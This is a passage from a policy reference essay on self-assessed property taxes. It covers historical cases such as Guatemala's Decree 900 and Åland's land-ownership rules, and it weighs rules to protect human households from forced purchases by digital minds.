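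Stone's *The strengths and pleasures of local history* retells the traditional story, in which the Minister of Lands called the trustees' bluff. Their letter allows a milder reading, because they had offered the state the choice themselves. On either reading, they were managing a dead man's investment and had stated the price in writing.

New Zealand owners could appeal their valuations to a review board, which owners under the self-assessed tax could not do. *A Land Tax Case*, in the Star (Christchurch), reported in February 1893 that the government had threatened to buy a Captain Russell's land at his own valuation plus 10% unless he agreed to the official one. He agreed so that he could appeal, and the board restored the lower figure he had accepted before. He kept the land and paid tax on that figure.

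In Guatemala the gap between the declared value and the claimed value was far larger. Decree 900, a 1952 land reform law, let the government take uncultivated land from large estates and pay for it in bonds, at the value the owner had declared for tax. The largest target was the United Fruit Company, an American firm that grew bananas there. Time reported that the government offered $594,572 for 233,973 acres at Tiquisate, near the Pacific coast, or $2.54 an acre, in bonds that paid 3% a year over 25 years.

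The company's first unofficial valuation was $11.5 million. The following year, the United States presented a formal claim on its behalf, which Time reported as $15,854,849, nearly 27 times the offer. The Nation's *When the United Fruit Company Tried to Buy Guatemala* gives larger totals, $1,185,000 offered and $19,355,000 claimed, probably because they include later takings. There had been at least one more order by then. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Guatemala to the Department of State* reports that the company was notified in August of the expropriation of another 174,000 acres on the Atlantic side.

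The bonds were worth even less than their face value. If investors could earn 5% elsewhere and the government repaid the bonds only when they matured, the Tiquisate offer was worth about $427,000.

The true value of the land probably lay between the two figures. United Fruit had a reason to name a low value while it was paying tax and a high one once it was claiming compensation. The land was also not its best. According to Time, the government's order covered 125,000 acres of woods and brush and 87,000 acres that the company leased to others, and did not include the planted bananas. But the company needed reserve land, because a fungus kept ruining its plantations and forcing it to move.

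The government could take the land cheaply because the company had declared low values when they only set its tax bill, and understating them cost almost nothing. The reform then turned those values into sale prices. If the land was really worth the sum claimed and the land tax was 1% a year, the company had been saving about $153,000 a year by understating, and it stood to lose $15.3 million, or a hundred years of savings.

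Unlike United Fruit, a household under the tax would know from the start that its property could be bought at the declared price. But if it could not afford to raise that price when richer buyers arrived, it would be in the same position as United Fruit, because a price that had been safe before would now be a bargain for them.

The order also covered 12,000 acres that the company lent to its workers to grow corn and beans. The workers had no part in choosing the declared value. Tenants under the tax would be in a similar position, because their landlord's declared price would determine how easily a stranger could buy the land they lived on.

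In the eighteen months the law was in force, the government distributed land to about 500,000 people who had little, a sixth of the population. United Fruit lobbied Washington against the law, and in June 1954 a coup organised by the CIA removed President Jacobo Árbenz. Historians disagree about how much the company's losses mattered compared with fear of communism. But the company had a powerful government to support its claim that compensation at the price it had declared itself was confiscation, and few owners of a single house could expect that kind of help.

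### Radio spectrum and digital art

The tax should be easier to try on radio spectrum than on land, since the public already owns spectrum and a forced sale wouldn't take anyone's home. No regulator appears to have adopted the self-assessed licences that Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang proposed, or Weyl and Zhang's later auction version.

The US Federal Communications Commission moved the other way in the 3.5 gigahertz band, which it was opening to new users. In 2018 it replaced its planned three-year licences with renewable ten-year ones, after mobile carriers argued that three years was too short to justify building a network. Carriers had an obvious interest in longer licences, so the episode is poor evidence that the tax would discourage investment. It better illustrates how hard it is to persuade existing users to give up secure rights, even in spectrum, where economists think the case for the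 tax is strongest.

Private experiments have gone further than regulators, but on a much smaller scale. The best known is a digital artwork called *This Artwork Is Always On Sale*, which the developer Simon de la Rouviere launched on the Ethereum blockchain in 2019. The holder declares a price and keeps a deposit, from which a program continuously pays the tax to the artist. Anyone can buy the work at the declared price without the holder's consent. If the deposit runs out, the holder loses the work without payment.

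This is the closest match to Posner and Weyl's rules, because any stranger can buy and the program enforces the sale. But its rule for unpaid tax is harsher, since under their proposal a household that lost its home would still receive its declared price.

Systematic figures on prices, turnover and lapses in such projects are hard to find, and a few sales of one artwork among enthusiasts would be weak evidence about housing. People quickly buy ordinary Ethereum names that lapse, but these sales aren't evidence about forced sale, because owners can refuse to sell while they keep paying. The only evidence on very rich buyers is the anecdotal report by Hanson's reader about games that use the tax, and unlike someone who loses a home, a player who loses a game can stop playing.

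### How far the cases reach

The cases differ in three ways that matter for an economy of digital minds: whether owners faced a real threat of purchase, whether the buyers were richer than the owners, and whether anyone could lose their home.

| Case | Who could buy | Was purchase a real threat? | Were buyers richer than owners? | Were homes included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound Dues | The king | Unclear | Usually, one ship at a time | No |
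| Taiwan, 1954–1977 | The government | Hardly | Yes | Yes, at a lower rate |
| New Zealand, 1890s | The government | Yes, for large estates in dispute | Yes | Not a target |
| Guatemala, 1952–1954 | The government | Yes | Richer than most landowners, but weaker than United Fruit and its backers | Not a target |
| Spectrum proposals | Any firm | Never tried | Never tried | No |
| Always-for-sale art | Anyone | Yes | Sometimes, probably | No |

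Only Taiwan's system included homes, and the state there hardly ever bought property. The owners who faced a real threat of purchase were mostly large landholders or art collectors. These cases therefore provide no evidence of what ordinary families declare when a stranger might really buy their house, or how many of them sell, and none involved digital buyers.

A government is also an imperfect stand-in for rich private buyers. It has far more money than any household, but it rarely wants most people's land, and voters may punish it for taking their homes. That may be part of why Taiwan rarely used its long-standing right to buy. Private buyers would not answer to voters, and owners facing many determined buyers would see the danger and declare higher prices if they could afford the tax. The under-declaring that Chang found may be a poor guide to such a market.

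Taiwan's experience may be a better guide to the years before digital minds start looking for land. If few people were bidding for ordinary homes, owners would learn, as the Taiwanese did, that declaring a low price is safe and saves tax. A whole country might settle into that habit, leaving many declared prices well below what the homes were worth to the people living in them. When digital minds started looking for land, they could at first buy at those prices.

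The Guatemalan case shows how forced sales could go for the first owners they reached. It is also evidence that a lawful process may not be a quiet one. The government followed its own statute and paid the price the owner had named, but the dispute still drew in the United States within two years because the owner was powerful. If the losers were scattered households that had each declared too little, the process might meet much less resistance, at least until displaced owners made up a large share of the voters.

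## Rules on what can be taken and who may buy

Taiwan's householders kept their homes mainly because officials did not use their right to buy them. A written limit on forced purchases would give households more to rely on. Any such limit is worth checking for its effects on a household's yearly tax, the price a willing seller gets, and how people use the land.

The table applies the rules in this section to the earlier district. A plot there is worth $60,000 a year to digital minds and $15,000 a year to human buyers, the tax is 2.5%, and other investments return 5%. Household budgets for the tax run evenly from nothing to $40,000 a year. (The calculations and examples are this reference's own, with invented figures, unless a source is named.)

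| Rule | Yearly tax to keep the plot | What a willing seller gets | Households that cannot afford to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $20,000 | $800,000 | 50% |
| Homes exempt | nothing | $800,000 | none |
| 0.25% rate on long-held homes | $2,000 | $800,000 | 5% |
| Occupier may match any bid | $20,000 | $800,000 | 50% |
| Buyers get a 20-year lease | $15,300 | $612,000, and the land back later | 38% |
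| Only humans may buy land at all | $5,000 | $200,000 | 12.5% |
| Only humans may force a sale, and may never pass the land to a digital mind | $5,000 | $800,000 | 12.5% |

### Exempting a home and a basic allotment

If nobody could force the sale of a home, the government would have to leave it untaxed or go back to official valuations, because an owner who could refuse every buyer would declare a price of one dollar.

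The owner could still sell to a digital mind for $800,000. A human who meant to live there could compete better than before, since he would owe no tax. He could match the digital mind's offer if he could raise the money and the plot were worth $40,000 a year to him, two thirds of what it was worth to the digital mind. At a 7% tax, the plot would need to be worth only 42% as much to him as to the digital mind.

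The drawback is that a household getting $20,000 a year from its plot could keep out a buyer who would get $60,000, and developers would face the holdout problem again. Posner and Weyl give some reason to think society could bear this. They call ordinary property, such as homes and cars, the most ambitious use of the tax but not necessarily the most important, because business assets are worth more in total.

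A rule protecting homes would have to define a home, or a company could protect its computing hall by paying a caretaker to live beside it. Protection limited by value would weaken as bids rose, while protection limited by area would not. If the first $500,000 of a home were free of tax but buyers could still force a sale, 19% of the district would have to leave when plots sold for $800,000 and 69% when they sold for $1.6 million.

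An exemption also protects only the plot itself, but much of a home's value depends on its neighbours, as on the Scrabble players' street. A family could keep its exempt house while buyers took the school, the shops and the fields around it. Fennell thinks this dependence between properties makes the tax "unworkable as presently conceived."

A basic allotment of land and energy would protect people who own no home. Humanity uses about 21,000 kilowatt-hours of energy per person each year, which solar panels could supply from about a fifteenth of an acre per person. Food needs much more land. If each person needs half an acre, eight billion people need four billion acres, roughly all the world's cropland. A food allotment for everyone would therefore take nearly all cropland off the market at today's yields, though better yields would reduce the amount needed.

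Most people would not farm their half acre, so they would probably hold a share in farmland or its harvest. If they could sell the share, the poorest would eventually have to, but a ban on sales would leave them no way to raise money on it in an emergency. Letting them rent it out for a year at a time would allow them to raise some money without permanently losing the share.

### A very low rate for long-held homes

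Posner and Weyl favour low tax rates for some property, including things that become more valuable to an owner the longer she has them and things with many close substitutes. Many family homes fit both descriptions. Posner and Weyl would also want some proof that a thing belonged in a low-tax category such as heirlooms, and a home would need similar checks.

At a rate of 0.25%, a household that could spend $10,000 a year on the tax could declare $4 million. The owner in the earlier example, whose buyers might pay up to $10 million, would declare about $5.4 million and owe $13,500 a year, compared with $490,000 at a 10% tax. Her chance of selling each year would still be 46%, but far more households could afford to wait for such a price.

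A low rate delays the problem but does not remove it. If the rate is ten times lower, bids can reach ten times the level before the same household has to leave. That adds about 46 years if bids outgrow budgets by 5% a year, but less than 12 years at 20%.

Moving would become expensive, because an owner who bought another $800,000 home would start again at 2.5% and pay $18,000 a year more, so some people would stay in houses that no longer suited them. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of American property tax assessment, similarly warns that a sudden rise in tax when a home sells could add friction to the housing market. It also finds that the caps some states place on the yearly growth of assessed values limit how far officials can shift tax onto undervalued homes, which tend to be the expensive ones. A low rate for long residence would likewise save the most money for long-standing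 owners of the most valuable sites.

### A right to match any bid

A rule could require a buyer to announce his bid and give the occupier sixty days to keep her home by declaring that price or a higher one. If she did nothing, he would buy it at the price she had already declared.

This would largely end the race between fast buyers and slow owners. In the $200,000 house example, the first bid would alert the owner to the news, and she could raise her price in time. But sixty days' warning does not help a household that cannot pay the tax. In the district, a household that matched the bid would owe $20,000 a year, so half the households would still have to leave.

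The right to match a bid and keep the property would be most useful to people with money. A rich owner could declare one dollar, pay almost no tax, and raise her price whenever a bid arrived. A household living on $10,000 a year could not risk that, because if it couldn't match a bid, it would lose its home for a dollar. The government could charge back tax on the difference between the declared price and the matched bid, but this would also be harder on people without savings. An owner who had declared $200,000 and matched a bid of $800,000 would owe $45,000 for three years of back tax.

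If the occupier is a tenant, her right to match a buyer's offer reduces what her landlord can get. Suppose a house is equally likely to be worth $300,000 or $500,000, and only the tenant knows which. A buyer who offers $400,000 will get the house only when it is worth $300,000, because otherwise she will match him. He therefore offers $300,000, and a landlord with a $500,000 house struggles to sell it for its full value.

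In New Zealand, Māori freehold land passes down in Māori families and often has a hundred or more owners. Under a 1993 act, owners who want to sell must first offer the land to a preferred group that includes relatives with ties to it. A sale usually also needs the agreement of people holding three quarters of the shares, and a special court must confirm it.

Māori owned nearly all of New Zealand before European settlement. They now hold about 1.4 million hectares under this kind of title, roughly 5% of the country, and that area has changed little since the act. Keeping the land has had drawbacks. Banks hesitate to lend against it because they could not easily sell it, and government reviews have described much of it as underused. Some of the underuse comes from having so many owners, which would be a problem even if the land were easy to sell.

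### Leases in place of title

A buyer could instead get the use of the land for a fixed term, after which the land would return to the household. In the district, a digital mind would pay $612,000 for twenty years, about three quarters of the price of the title. The household would need to declare only that much to keep the land, and its tax would fall from $20,000 to $15,300 a year. This assumes that the household's right to get the land back is untaxed and that nobody can force it to sell that right.

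A lease suits buyers who are growing quickly. If digital minds could earn 20% a year elsewhere, they would pay 98% as much for a twenty-year lease as for the title, because income after that would hardly matter to them. The owner would get almost the full price, and the land would return to her when the lease ended. If it had become more valuable by then, she or her children would benefit, unlike a household that had sold its title for a capped price. However, she might get back a plot covered by an old computing hall, with none of her former neighbours around it.

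Leases also discourage care of the land, as Vickrey's one-year tenancies would. Posner and Weyl observe that a licence holder with a fixed term has a strong incentive to exploit the asset in the last years, and they think their tax is better in this respect. If a leaseholder put up a building that would earn steadily for forty years, he would capture about 73% of its value by building at the start of a twenty-year lease, but only 25% with five years left. Computer chips wear out or go out of date within a few years, so the problem would matter more for soil and buildings than for the machines.

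Leases have to end in practice for owners to keep control of their land. Some Māori reserved land was let on leases that tenants could renew forever, with rent reviews only every 21 years. The owners kept legal title but had little control over the land, and inflation eroded their rents until a reform in 1997 raised them and made reviews more frequent.

### Forced purchase open only to humans

The simplest version would let digital minds buy from willing sellers but allow only biological humans to force a sale. By itself this would achieve almost nothing, because a human dealer could force a household to sell at its declared price and then resell the plot to a digital mind for $800,000. The dealer would therefore be willing to pay the household nearly that much.

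The government would also have to restrict what happens to the land afterwards. The next table shows the effect of making the dealer wait before reselling to a digital mind, if he can rent the plot to humans for $15,000 a year in the meantime.

| Wait before resale to a digital mind | Most a human dealer would bid | Households that cannot afford to stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | $800,000 | 50% |
| 10 years | $491,000 | 31% |
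| 30 years | $269,000 | 17% |
| Forever | $200,000 | 12.5% |

If the ban on resale is permanent, a household faces only human competition for its home, and can still sell to a digital mind for $800,000 if it wants to leave. Barring digital minds from all purchases would protect no additional households from being forced out and would cost every willing seller $600,000, but it would keep the neighbourhood from emptying through voluntary sales. People who wanted to sell would have a strong reason to vote against a complete ban, and they might well be the majority.

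### Front buyers and companies

Åland, a self-governing, Swedish-speaking group of islands in Finland, has long dealt with people trying to get round a limit of this kind. Owning land there normally requires the right of domicile, and anyone without it needs a permit. According to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *The special status of the Åland Islands*, children inherit the right from either parent. Immigrants can apply for it after five years if they are Finnish citizens and know enough Swedish, and people who live elsewhere for more than five years lose it.

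The current rules are in Ålands författningssamling's *Landskapslag om jordförvärvsrätt och jordförvärvstillstånd* (2024). They cover leases as well as ownership, though a tenant may rent the same home for up to five years without a permit. They also cover a preliminary contract if it gives the buyer control of the land before the sale. Officials must refuse an applicant who is acting for someone else or has set up an artificial arrangement to get round the law.

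Åland's government examines applications to acquire land one at a time. In Ålands landskapsregering (2018), officials considered a purchase that met the usual conditions, but the contract also entitled the buyers to almost 8,000 square metres more for free once they had lived on the islands for five years. They concluded that the contract seemed intended to get round the limits. In Ålands landskapsregering (2019), officials saw no sign of a front buyer, because the current owner had held part of the property since 1967 and was giving it to a grandchild.

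When Åland's government turned down an application for a 1,000-square-metre holiday property, it gave the buyer six months to transfer the property to someone entitled to own it. If the buyer did not, the government would order a public auction (Ålands landskapsregering, 2021). A buyer in that position may get most of the money back, so a government would need harsher penalties if software proposed thousands of purchases a day. It also could not consider each application so carefully.

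Suppose a digital mind values a $200,000 plot at $800,000 and pays a human to buy it through a forced sale. If the only risk is having to resell the plot for about $200,000, the digital mind would lose almost nothing by trying. If the government confiscates the plot without payment, the scheme still makes money on average unless officials catch at least three cases in four. A fine would make the scheme less attractive, as would limiting each person to one forced purchase and requiring them to live there. The digital mind would then need a different human for every plot, but it could pay each of them well out of the $600,000 gain.

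Companies are harder to exclude. An Åland company can get a permit for a particular activity if it has been based there long enough, the land suits the activity, and at least two thirds of its board members have the right of domicile or have lived on the islands for five years. On land zoned for business, one such board member can be enough. Officials may add conditions on the transfer of shares, and the board members must have a real connection to the company. But a board of local people who approved whatever an AI system recommended could satisfy the residence test.

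Outsiders can also buy a flat in Åland without a permit, because shares in an apartment company count as movable property, according to Nordic Co-operation's *Housing in Åland*. A rule that covered land but not shares in companies that own land would leave digital minds a similar way around it. In the United States, the first buyers would be human-owned companies, so a rule that counted such companies as human would not stop them from buying land.

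Families have found ways around American laws on who may own land. From 1913 California barred Asian immigrants who could not become citizens from owning farmland, and many Japanese parents bought it in the names of their American-born children. Those laws were racist, and courts eventually struck them down. Limiting land purchases by digital minds would raise a similar objection if those minds had the same moral status as humans.

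### What existing limits have done to prices and holdings

Good evidence on prices is scarce. The speaker of Åland's parliament wrote in her foreword to *Den åländska hembygdsrätten* (ed. Spiliopoulou Åkermark, 2007) that surprisingly little had been documented about how the right of domicile came about and worked in practice.

Åland's rules mostly affect holiday homes and investors. Åland Living tells newcomers that the government almost always grants a permit for their own residence if they meet the conditions. The refusals reviewed here concern leisure use. In one, reported in Ålands landskapsregering (2023), an applicant who had never lived on the islands wanted 19 hectares, part of it on the water. The rules probably lower the price of shoreline and farmland more than the price of village houses, since outsiders with money would mainly want the shore.

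People who do not live in Denmark, and have not previously lived there for at least five years, need permission to buy a holiday home there, and they usually get it only if they have strong ties to the country. The European Union accepts this restriction under a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty. The restriction has kept most of the coast's holiday homes in Danish hands, and prices are presumably lower than if buyers from Germany, a much larger country, could bid freely. But Germans account for most of the nights that visitors spend in rented Danish holiday homes, so owners recover some of the lost sale price as rent, and the excluded buyers still use the land. Digital minds barred from buying land could not use a house by the week, but they could rent a field for twenty years if the law allowed it.

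More than two dozen American states limit foreign ownership of farmland. At the end of 2023, foreign investors held nearly 46 million acres, or about 3.6%, of the country's privately owned agricultural land, and Canadians held the largest share of this. Investors linked to China, the main target of recent laws, held about 277,000 acres, or roughly 0.02% of the privately owned total. Excluding buyers who hold so little land can hardly have affected farm prices in general, though a few sellers may have lost their best offer.

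Officials can trace a company's ownership through a few parent companies. In 2023 Arkansas ordered a seed company to sell 160 acres because its parent, the Swiss firm Syngenta, belonged to a Chinese state-owned group. Officials would find it much harder to detect that software with its own aims controls a company whose shareholders are all American.

These laws kept out modest numbers of foreigners. Digital minds might bring most of the money in the market, so excluding them could cost human sellers and any government hoping to tax the sales far more than these laws did.

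### Taxing only public resources or digital minds' assets

Posner and Weyl expect the fewest difficulties with radio spectrum, internet names and leases of natural resources, and would start there. For spectrum, they suggest starting with channels that nobody holds, such as some in rural areas and some the military used to occupy. Companies that had paid large sums for existing licences would fight a tax on them.

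Posner and Weyl would let a television station list its channel together with the transmitters that work only on it, and list everything else separately. A station that lost its channel could then move to another and keep its studios and programmes.

If the tax were limited to spectrum, households would face no tax on their homes and no forced sale, and could still sell at the usual price. But Posner and Weyl's list of public resources also includes grazing land, fisheries, energy resources, electricity networks and public housing. A rancher might lose the public pasture that his own land depends on, and a digital mind could bid for the poorest tenants' building. Exempting private homes would not help the rancher or the tenants, so a public-resources rule would need its own exceptions for housing, and for the food and energy that people cannot do without.

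The tax could also apply only to what digital minds own, including any land they buy from willing sellers. A human could force them to sell that land at the price they declared, and human homeowners would owe nothing. The two-thirds advantage from the home exemption would also apply, though few people could raise $800,000 to use it. Digital minds would try to put their assets in human names, so the government would again have to identify front buyers, this time to determine who owed the tax.

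Forced sale would also raise the question of whether anyone should be able to buy the computer a digital mind runs on, which is closer to a body than to a house. If somebody could buy it at the declared price, the mind would need time to move to other hardware and money to pay for it. A rich mind with several copies could move easily, but one that earned barely enough to run might be unable to afford the tax on a price high enough to deter buyers. The argument for a basic allotment for humans would then apply to its hardware too.
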